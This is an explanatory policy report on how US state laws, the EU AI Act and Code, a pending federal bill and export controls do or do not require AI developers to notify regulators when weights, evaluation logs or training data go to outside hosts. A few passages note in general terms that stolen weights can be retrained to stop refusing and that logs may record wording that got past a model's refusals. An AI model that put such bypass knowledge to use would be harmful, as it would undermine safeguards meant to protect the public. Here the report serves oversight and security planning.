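# Regulatory notice and oversight of AI developers' use of outside cloud and subcontracted hosting

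## What does an AI developer hand over when it uses an outside host?

Companies that build large AI models keep much of their most valuable material on machines that other companies own. An outside host, meaning any company other than the developer that stores the developer's material or runs its models, usually receives some mix of model weights, evaluation logs and training data. Regulatory notice of outside hosting is a duty to tell a public body about the arrangement, sometimes before it starts and sometimes only once it is running. Banking, data protection and export control all have relevant rules. What the host receives determines how useful a notice is to an overseer, which is a regulator or other public body responsible for supervising the developer.

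### Weights, logs and data

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. According to the US research organisation RAND (2024), a thief would want them more than anything else a developer has, because they let the thief run the model without training it. Reproducing a leading model takes computing power, data and know-how (training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million). Running a stolen copy takes only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimated that running a copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

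The developer's monitoring and usage limits don't apply to a copy of the model. Whoever has a copy can ask it anything, train it further so that it stops refusing, and pass it on, and nobody can get it back. RAND counts at least one model, and arguably two, that ranked among the most capable of their time and had leaked irreversibly by 2024. A copy also reveals some of the methods behind the model (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*).

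A set of weights is large but not hard to move. One trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which can be copied in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, an ordinary speed in a data centre. The size also depends on the number format. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a system that the Chinese developer released for anyone to download in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a four-bit format for the weights. The weights would fill 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each, compared with 5.6 terabytes at two bytes. A user on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, put the actual files at about 1.56 terabytes, because some parts of the model keep a larger format.

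Serving users takes many copies of the weights, because the chips that answer a request need the weights in their own memory and each group of machines that works on its own needs a full copy. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and production traffic takes several machines, according to vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a guide from the makers of a program for running models. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published figures for its whole service in early 2025. Each unit for reading prompts spanned 4 machines and each unit for writing answers spanned 18, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). The service peaked at 278 machines for two models together, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. If each unit held a full copy of one model's weights, as the design implies, DeepSeek ran at least 15 copies at that peak and possibly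 close to 70, depending on the mix of units.

The copies are also spread geographically, partly for capacity and partly for legal reasons. With the "global" option in Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, requests go to any region that has free machines. Customers who must keep their data in one part of the world pay 10 percent more for an option that does so. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists 27 regions, from Cape Town to São Paulo, in which Amazon's cloud customers can call Claude models. These regions may not each hold a copy of the weights, because a request that enters in one region may travel to another. But seven of them offer to handle a request entirely within the region, which is hard to do without a copy there. The weights are therefore probably in several places at once, and those places probably change with demand.

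Evaluation logs are records of a model's inputs, outputs and actions while people test its abilities and safety. A thief can't run them like model weights, and the case for guarding them rests mostly on inference from what they contain. If testers checked whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, the log may contain any help it gave. It may also contain the wording that got past the model's refusals, which could keep working on the public version until the developer fixes it. A rival that trains on the test questions can pass the test without its model being any safer. Logs are also mostly text, so they are likely to be far smaller than weights and easier to steal unnoticed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a similar worry about the methods behind AI models, which can leak through documents, conversations or a visible screen. An overseer also has to worry about losing the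 logs, because they are evidence for or against a developer's safety claims. A host could delete them by mistake or lock the developer out during a billing dispute.

Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND noted, so other people already have much of it, and an outsider who obtained it would still need the computing power to train on it. The sensitive part is what isn't public, such as users' conversations or worked examples that the developer paid experts to write. Someone who can alter the data can plant examples that change how the next model behaves. A duty that applies to personal data will cover some of this material but may well not cover the model's weights.

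### The companies in between

Several companies may stand between a developer and the machine that holds its files. The developer often deals with a general cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, which rents out computing power along with storage, key management and many other services. A specialist GPU cloud rents out little besides machines full of AI chips (GPUs, originally designed for graphics). Either may keep its machines in a building owned by a data-centre landlord, which supplies power, cooling and locked doors. The landlord would normally have no login to the machines, but its staff may have physical access to them.

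Data vendors and outside evaluators are separate from that stack. A data vendor collects, sells or labels training data. It may keep a copy of what it sold, and it also receives the model's answers if the developer sends them out for labelling. An outside evaluator tests the model, often by sending it prompts over the internet, though some tests need the weights. The tests produce logs, which may well be stored in the evaluator's own account with a cloud company.

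A subcontractor is a company that the host, or another supplier, uses to do part of the work. The hosting chain is the line of companies from the developer through its host to every subcontractor that can access the material, and it can be several companies long. A duty to report "the host" might cover only the company the developer hires directly.

### Who runs the model

Renting a machine and handing over a model are different things, though the same cloud company may offer both.

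In a developer-run arrangement, the developer rents machines and operates the model itself. It copies the encrypted weights into storage in its account with the host, and its own software decrypts them and loads them into the chips. Users' requests go to that software, and the developer decides what to log. A current example is the version of Claude that Microsoft's customers can buy under the label "Hosted on Azure" (Microsoft's cloud). According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates this service on Azure machines. The prompts and answers that Anthropic retains, including those that its safety systems flag for review, stay on Azure. Safety scores, identifiers and billing records, which contain no prompts or answers, go to Anthropic's own systems.

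A developer that rents machines from AWS can choose to manage the keys that decrypt its model weights. AWS offers "customer managed" keys, which the customer creates and controls; "AWS managed" keys, which sit in the customer's account but which only AWS can administer; and "AWS owned" keys, which AWS keeps to itself. AWS states that only accounts under the customer's administration can use a customer managed key to decrypt anything. The developer's control still has two limits. AWS's hardware stores the key, and the weights are decrypted in memory while the model runs, unless the machine uses confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted from the machine's operator during processing).

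In a cloud-run arrangement, the developer delivers the model, and the cloud company operates it on its own platform and sells access. AWS's *Data protection* gives the steps for Bedrock, AWS's platform for models from many developers. The developer delivers its model to AWS. Bedrock then copies the developer's software for running and training the model into special accounts, one per developer in each region, which AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer can't get into those accounts, and so it can't see the logs or what users type. Presumably the keys to the weights are AWS's too, since the developer administers no account there in which to hold one. (The key that Microsoft lets its customers manage, on its own platform for OpenAI's models, protects the customers' stored data, which is a separate matter from the weights.)

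The host holds the logs of what users do. According to the European version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to two recent Claude models for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers. Its staff may read what the automated checks flag, and it doesn't share the retained material with the developer. Microsoft likewise has its own employees review flagged prompts and doesn't make those prompts available to OpenAI. An overseer that asked the developer how people were misusing its model might therefore learn little, and would have to ask the host. Evaluation logs from the developer's own tests, however, stay wherever the developer ran the tests.

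Product names don't reliably show which hosting arrangement applies. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported in July that on Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models and Anthropic runs Claude. Google Cloud sells Google-managed and Anthropic-managed versions of Claude, both of which run on Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. AWS names itself as the operator of Bedrock and Anthropic as the operator of Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says that data for the latter is processed outside the AWS boundary. A notice that said only "we use AWS" would not tell an overseer whether the developer had handed over the weights, the keys or the logs.

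### Kinds of notice

Ostrel is an invented California developer that runs its own one-trillion-parameter model on machines rented from a large cloud company. On 1 March it plans to start copying the model's weights, which take up two terabytes, to a specialist GPU cloud that leases its space from a data-centre landlord. Ostrel will run the model there itself and also test new versions, so evaluation logs will build up on the new machines. It will not move the training data.

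Ostrel owes its overseer different things under different kinds of duty. The table lists these duties from least to most constraining. The 30-day periods are illustrative.

| Duty | What Ostrel must do | What happens if the overseer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Keep a list of its hosting arrangements or storage locations, and supply it on a set date or on request | The move goes ahead on 1 March, and the overseer may not learn of it for months |
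| Notice after the fact | Report the move by 31 March | The move has already happened |
| Advance notice | Report the plan by 30 January | The move goes ahead on 1 March |
| Non-objection | File the plan by 30 January and wait out the 30 days | The move goes ahead on 1 March |
| Prior approval | Apply, and wait for consent | Ostrel can't move |

Under both advance notice and non-objection, Ostrel can go ahead with the move if the overseer says nothing. An objection stops the move under non-objection, but under plain advance notice the overseer has to find some other power to stop it. Under prior approval, Ostrel cannot move until the overseer agrees. An overseer with too few staff will therefore hold up nearly every move under prior approval and allow nearly every move under non-objection.

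The order is based on who decides, and it only loosely reflects how long Ostrel would have to wait. A 90-day advance notice would delay Ostrel longer than a ten-day non-objection period. The bottom of the scale is also somewhat unclear, since a register that Ostrel had to update before using a new host would work much like advance notice.

For weights in particular, it matters a lot whether the overseer is told before or after they are copied. The transfer might take Ostrel half an hour. An overseer that learned of it on 31 March could order Ostrel to delete the new copy, but would have to rely on Ostrel and the new host to confirm that no other copy remained. Notice on 30 January would be better, though perhaps by less than it seems, because Ostrel may well have signed the contract in December. A rule that counts back from the first copy of the weights would still let Ostrel commit its money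 before the overseer knew anything.

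## Do laws on frontier AI require notice before a developer uses an outside host?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models, but none of these laws requires a developer to tell a regulator before it puts model weights on another company's machines. The three state laws require large developers to publish a description of how they protect their weights, which doesn't have to name a host. The EU comes closest to requiring notice. Developers that follow its code of practice keep a list of every place where they store weights, and the regulator can probably demand that list, but developers don't have to send it in when they add a host.

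### What the state laws make developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of three state laws on frontier AI, and New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. All three cover frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

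*California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including the developer's cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

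That line is nearly all SB 53 contains on the security of weights, and it concerns theft and leaks more than hosting, since a developer that copies its own weights to a new host has authorised the transfer. The law doesn't define "unreleased", which presumably covers any weights the developer hasn't published for download, even if it already sells access to the model. A developer would find it hard to describe its weight security honestly without mentioning that other companies hold copies, but it could mention this in general terms. It may also redact the published version to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, and could easily justify cutting a list of data centres. It has to describe what it cut and why, and keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that text to the state.

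New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it, has the same line about weights as California's law, but it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York therefore has a somewhat better argument against a framework full of generalities. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows California's version and makes frameworks compulsory from 1 January 2028.

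All three laws also include storage in their definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A framework that ignored where the weights were stored would arguably leave out part of what the law requires the developer to manage. This argument is limited because the harm has to come from a single incident of a listed type, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. A duty to manage storage risks also wouldn't require the developer to tell anyone where the weights are stored.

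The other documents that developers must produce don't fill the gap. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report gives the release date, supported languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. Handing weights to a cloud company that will run the model and sell access may well count as deployment, since the laws define deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. But developers must report only on new or substantially modified models, so adding a second host for the same model doesn't require a new report. Giving the model to an outside evaluator doesn't require one either, because the definition of deploying excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

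Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use* of their models, normally every three months. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the state's emergency management agency. A developer that had assessed the risks of a new host might mention them in the summary, but it probably wouldn't have to, because storing weights with another company isn't obviously a use of the model.

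### The legal force of a framework

All three laws require a developer to follow the framework it wrote. In New York, if a large developer fails to do so, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed SB 315 (the text as it left its first chamber) sets the same maximums. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

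A developer could therefore bind itself to give a state advance notice. If it committed in its framework to reporting each new host 30 days ahead, skipping a report would break the law. But the developer can also remove that commitment, and it has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. It could drop the commitment on 1 March, move the weights that afternoon, and publish the revised framework on 31 March.

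Whether a developer must revise its framework when it changes hosts depends on what the framework says. If it covers only encryption, access controls and monitoring, the developer can apply the same controls at a new host without revising it. If it names the host, the developer has to revise it or risk a separate penalty, since all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer implements its framework. A specific framework is therefore riskier for the developer than a vague one. Even a fairly detailed policy may leave room for argument, as in the dispute over how Anthropic's policy treats the staff of its cloud hosts, discussed later under the host's own access to weights.

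### Registration and audits in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois, unlike California, require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, these developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, even in part, without a current statement on file. The statement gives the developer's names, its principal address and offices in the state, its major owners and three contacts. It need not identify data centres or suppliers. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. The penalty for not having a current statement is $1,000 a day.

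New York could require developers to list their hosts in this statement without passing another law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", according to Public.Law's copy of the provision, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A new host would then presumably be a material change, and the developer would have to renew the statement. This would give the office a register of hosts but probably not advance notice, because the section sets no notice period before a change. Another section lets the office consider further reporting requirements that "facilitate safety and transparency", and a rule under that section might be able to require advance notice.

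No such rule appears to exist yet, but one is plausible. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. The office could also ask a developer through its named contact, whose duties include receiving the office's inquiries, though the act doesn't expressly require an answer. Illinois's law has the same wording about required information, but its agency has no general power to add new reports.

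Choosing a host could require a developer to file something in advance in one unusual case. If a developer with no customers or offices in Illinois rents machines in a data centre near Chicago to run its model, it would arguably begin operating a frontier model partly in Illinois and would need a disclosure statement on file first. The statement wouldn't name the host, and a developer that sells nationwide will have filed already.

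Illinois also requires independent third-party audits, and was the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and transparency duties. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Its report must assess the developer's internal controls, including who is responsible for making sure that employees and contractors carry out the framework. An outside host is a contractor in the ordinary sense, so a careful auditor may well look at the hosting contracts. The state receives a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of the developer getting it, and the redactions still apply if the state asks for the report itself, so the auditor would probably know more about hosting than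 the agency.

### The European register

The EU instead combines a general duty in its AI Act with a voluntary code that fills in the details. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect the cybersecurity of the model and of its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused.

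Under Appendix 4.2 of the Code, a signatory keeps a secure internal register of all devices and locations where it stores unreleased weights. It also sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and restricts physical access to the systems that hold them. These duties last until the signatory publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. It may replace one of these measures with another that meets the same objective. The register's objective is accountability over every stored copy.

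Ostrel, the invented California developer from the previous section, would have to add the new GPU cloud to its register when it started copying weights there on 1 March. This is fairly simple when the developer runs its own model, but harder in a cloud-run arrangement such as Amazon's Bedrock, where the developer would depend on the host to report where the copies are. Even with ordinary rented storage, a customer usually knows the region and the account but not the physical drive. A register of "all devices" may in practice be a list of hosts, regions and accounts, and it isn't clear whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would accept that.

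Signatories to the Code send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time they place the model on the EU market, but they don't have to send the register. Under Measure 7.3, the report describes the developer's security goal (the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out) and the security measures it uses to meet it. A developer could meet this requirement without giving any addresses.

A change of host probably wouldn't require an update to the Model Report either. Signatories must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. The Code's examples include new capabilities, new uses, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. A change of host could qualify if the new host's security were much weaker, but not if it were equally secure. Signatories must also update the reports for their most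 capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. Moving a model to another data centre changes none of these. The AI Office gets any updated report within five business days.

The AI Office can very likely obtain the register on request. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the documents that a provider drew up to comply with Article 55, and any additional information necessary to assess compliance. A list of where the weights are is relevant to whether the developer protects them and their physical infrastructure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to back such requests with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request this information from developers that didn't sign the Code. They may have no register, but they would still have to say where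 their weights are.

However, the AI Office has to ask first. Its request must state a purpose and specify the information sought, and the answer describes the developer's hosting on one date only. It seems doubtful that the AI Office could make a standing request for a developer to report every new host, since Article 91 reads as a power to ask a particular provider a particular question.

### The pending FRONTIER Act

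The US has no federal law on frontier AI. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would create one and put the Commerce Department in charge, through a new Under Secretary for AI Security. As introduced, the bill would not require developers to name their hosts, either before or after they start using them.

Several of the bill's provisions relate indirectly to outside hosting. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, as the state laws' definitions do. Large developers would have to publish frameworks that cover cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights", a clearer term than "unreleased". They would also file a disclosure statement much like New York's, with names, offices, owners and contacts. The Under Secretary would prescribe the statement's form, but the bill omits New York's phrase about all the information that the office requires,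 so it would be harder to add hosts to the statement by regulation.

The bill would require one group, applicants for a verifier's licence, to tell Commerce which subcontractors they propose to use. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess how well they manage catastrophic risk. The bill's sponsors know how to write a subcontractor disclosure rule, but they did not include one for developers, even those with several companies in their hosting chain. The difference makes some sense, since Commerce would be licensing the verifier and needs to know who will do the work.

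Commerce could still learn about hosts in other ways. A developer that redacted its framework would have to send Commerce the unredacted text, which is an improvement on the state laws. A verifier would have access to the developer's records and systems and would report at least every six months. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time to monitor significant changes in risk, including after a substantial modification to the developer's "operations". A change of host might qualify, but Commerce would have to know about it before ordering an assessment.

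The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This list omits storage, although the definition of the risk includes it. An order could forbid a developer to run a model on a poorly secured host, but it probably couldn't stop the developer from keeping a copy there. An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer in the suspended activity, which could include a host that ran the model. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

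If the bill passed in its original form, it might also stop New York from adding a host register. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risks. A rule on where weights are stored would probably fall within that area. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has since changed her mind about this part. On 19 November she released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

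The bill's prospects are unclear. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be eligible for a floor vote in December. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. Trahan is now reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reported changes would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones. Trahan's office has not released the full text, so it could still include a duty to name hosts. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

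### The federal government's earlier attempt

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, very large models. The reports had to cover the "ownership and possession" of the model weights and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them. Companies that acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power. Together, the reports could have shown Commerce both the developer and the host in a hosting arrangement, although the order didn't settle whether a host that stores an encrypted copy of the weights "possesses" them.

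Commerce ran a pilot survey and proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Each quarter, companies would have had to notify Commerce if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. Commerce would then have sent them questions, including who owned and possessed the model weights, and they would have had 30 days to answer. Moving a finished model's weights wouldn't have triggered a notification, so Commerce would have learned of it, if at all, from a company's answers to these questions.

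President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never issued a final rule. Trump has since signed an order that sets up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call (2026) reported in June. Because the reviews are voluntary, they don't require anyone to report where their weights are.

### What overseers would learn from Ostrel's move

Suppose Ostrel counts as a large developer, sells its model in all these places and has signed the EU's Code. It copies its weights to the GPU cloud on 1 March 2027 and applies the same security measures there, and its framework doesn't name any host. The table shows what each overseer would receive. The last two rows are hypothetical, since neither set of rules is in force.

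| Rules | Overseer | What the move sets off | When the overseer would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Possibly never |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | Nothing, unless the department adds hosts to its form | Possibly never |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Nothing in 2027 | 2028 at the earliest, if an auditor's report mentions it |
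| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office | A new entry in Ostrel's own register | When it asks |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Commerce Department | Nothing directly | Within about six months, if Ostrel is big enough to need a verifier and the verifier reports it |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Commerce Department | Nothing directly | Around mid-May, if Ostrel had training to report and Commerce asked at once |

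If the framework named the old host, the first two rows would change slightly. Ostrel would have to publish a new version by 31 March, and the states could read it on Ostrel's website like anyone else. By then the copy would be a month old. No overseer in any row would learn of the move before 1 March unless the AI Office happened to ask Ostrel about its plans.

The laws differ more if something goes wrong at the new host. Suppose one of the GPU cloud's technicians copies the weights and sells them, and Ostrel finds out on 10 March. The three state laws count unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so Ostrel would not owe the states an incident report for the theft alone. If the theft led to an injury, Ostrel would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it in California and within 72 hours in New York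 and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement, so Commerce would get a report by 13 March. The EU's Code calls for an initial report of a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, in this case by 15 March. The states could therefore receive no official notice of either the move or the theft.

### Evaluation logs and training data

These laws give much less attention to evaluation logs. The state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but don't mention the underlying records. The EU's Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. The register in Appendix 4.2 covers only weights, so Ostrel could store transcripts of its model answering questions about pathogens on the GPU cloud without having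 to list them in the register.

Record-keeping rules provide most of the limited protection that logs have. The FRONTIER Act would go furthest, requiring the largest developers and their verifiers to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years and to show them to Commerce on request. Those materials probably include at least some evaluation logs. If a host deleted the only copy, the developer would be in breach, but Commerce might not find out until it asked for the file. The bill has no rule about who may store these materials or where.

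The rules on training data concern what the data contains. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Saxena notes, and the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement, but neither requires developers to disclose which company stores the data. The state frameworks also don't have to address tampering with training data, because their cybersecurity requirement covers only the modification of model weights. A developer may choose to include data security as part of managing catastrophic risk. The 2023 executive order came closer to covering tampering, because it required companies to report how they protected the integrity of the training process against sophisticated attackers, and poisoning the data is one way to attack that process.

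If Ostrel had moved only its training data, it wouldn't even have had to update its European register. Any duty to tell a regulator would have come from other laws, such as data protection rules if the data included users' conversations.

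## When must a government approve where AI models are trained or stored?

A US developer doesn't currently need a licence just to copy model weights to a host abroad. For 22 months a rule required one, but the government never enforced it. Current approval requirements cover the chips that train and run models, and some of the personal data that goes into them.

Most of these approvals come from export control, a government's system for deciding what may leave the country and who may receive it. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs this system for most commercial technology. An export licence is a form of prior approval, and sending a file to a server abroad can count as an export. The rules also cover a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and a "transfer (in-country)", which is a change of user or use within one foreign country.

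### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the first export control specifically on model weights. The Biden administration published it five days before leaving office. The control covered closed weights (those the developer hasn't published) of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Sending these weights to any foreign country required a licence unless an exception applied. The Commerce Department would presume approval for 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and presume denial for all other countries. The control also covered models trained abroad in data centres that ran on controlled US chips.

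Suppose Ostrel, the invented California developer, had a model above the threshold. It could have expected to get a licence to copy the weights to a GPU cloud in Japan, but probably not to one in Brazil unless an exception applied. Moving the weights between two US hosts would have required no licence, even if the new host was badly secured, because nothing would have left the country. The rule was therefore not a general check on outside hosting.

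According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), another aim of the licence was to have weights that went abroad stored under strict security conditions, and Commerce would have considered the requirements that the recipient had agreed to.

The rule also let data-centre operators get approval in advance, so that they wouldn't need a licence for each shipment of chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. "Universal" operators, from the US or certain allied and partner countries, could build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, while "national" operators could build only in specified locations and up to a specified scale. Commerce designed the scheme knowing that several companies in a hosting chain may share control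 of one data centre.

As a condition of approval, universal operators had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the US and certain allied and partner countries. Operators also had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres and supply chains, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Rhodium saw the design as a source of leverage because Commerce restricted exports worldwide, then offered exemptions to companies that accepted strict tracking and reporting.

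One of the conditions required universal operators to notify Commerce 60 days before moving chips between countries under their approval, or before building or installing a data centre in a country they hadn't already reported, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints trade rules. Commerce could respond by requiring a licence or adding conditions. This is close to non-objection, but the duty fell on the host and concerned chips and buildings, so a developer that moved its weights into a data centre the operator had already reported would not have triggered it.

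Most of the rule's duties were due to start on 15 May 2025, and the security requirements for approved operators in January 2026. Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. As a result, there is no evidence of how long Commerce would have taken to license weights, or whether it had the staff to judge a foreign host's security.

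### What still applies to weights

The rescission removed both the licence requirement for weights and its extension to models trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce didn't replace either.

General export rules still cover unpublished technology and software, and they presumably apply to closed weights. These rules mainly restrict exports to embargoed countries, to companies on government blacklists and for forbidden uses such as weapons of mass destruction. Ostrel couldn't send its weights to a host in Iran, but it could probably send them to an ordinary commercial host in Brazil without a licence. Storing unclassified software or technology abroad under strong end-to-end encryption doesn't count as an export, provided it isn't deliberately stored in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. This exemption wouldn't cover a host that runs the model,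 because running it requires decrypting the weights.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the Diffusion Rule and created a new kind of control. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced US chips without a licence, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. As demand for the chips fell in China, it rose in neighbouring countries whose data centres served Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The new rule is an "interim final rule", so it took effect when published on 19 November, while Commerce takes comments until 19 January 2027.

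A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre in any foreign country that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. The rule also applies if the data centre's customers have an ultimate parent headquartered in one of those places. D:5 is the US list of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

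Law firms differ in how they describe these customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes any company located in those countries, or owned or controlled by people there. In the rule itself, the licence requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The rule mentions ownership and control in the separate duty to check customers. A Shanghai address alone therefore doesn't make a German carmaker's office a covered customer, but the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shanghai is covered.

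The threshold is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, at its peak, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. (A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.) Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

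12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

A cluster of 757 H100s is under the limit and 758 exceed it, hence the commonly quoted figure of about 750. The number is much smaller for newer chips. The *National Law Review* puts it at 223 of Nvidia's B300s, or four full racks of 72.

This threshold is low compared with what frontier training needs. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the US state laws on frontier AI begin to apply. The Diffusion Rule let each customer receive more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. However, 757 chips could train a smaller model or run many copies of a large one, so the low threshold makes more sense if Commerce also wants to limit the use of finished models.

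A data centre can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several sites, because the rule counts access across "linked data centres", meaning networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Cloud regions often work roughly like this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule doesn't make clear whether access counts together when one host serves two unrelated Chinese customers, each with 500 H100s.

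The duty to get a licence continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Germany buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, Commerce treats the change of use as a transfer within Germany. The data centre then needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved and even if another company imported them. The rule has no exemption for data centres run by US companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It does exempt computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to Commerce. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips were never exported.

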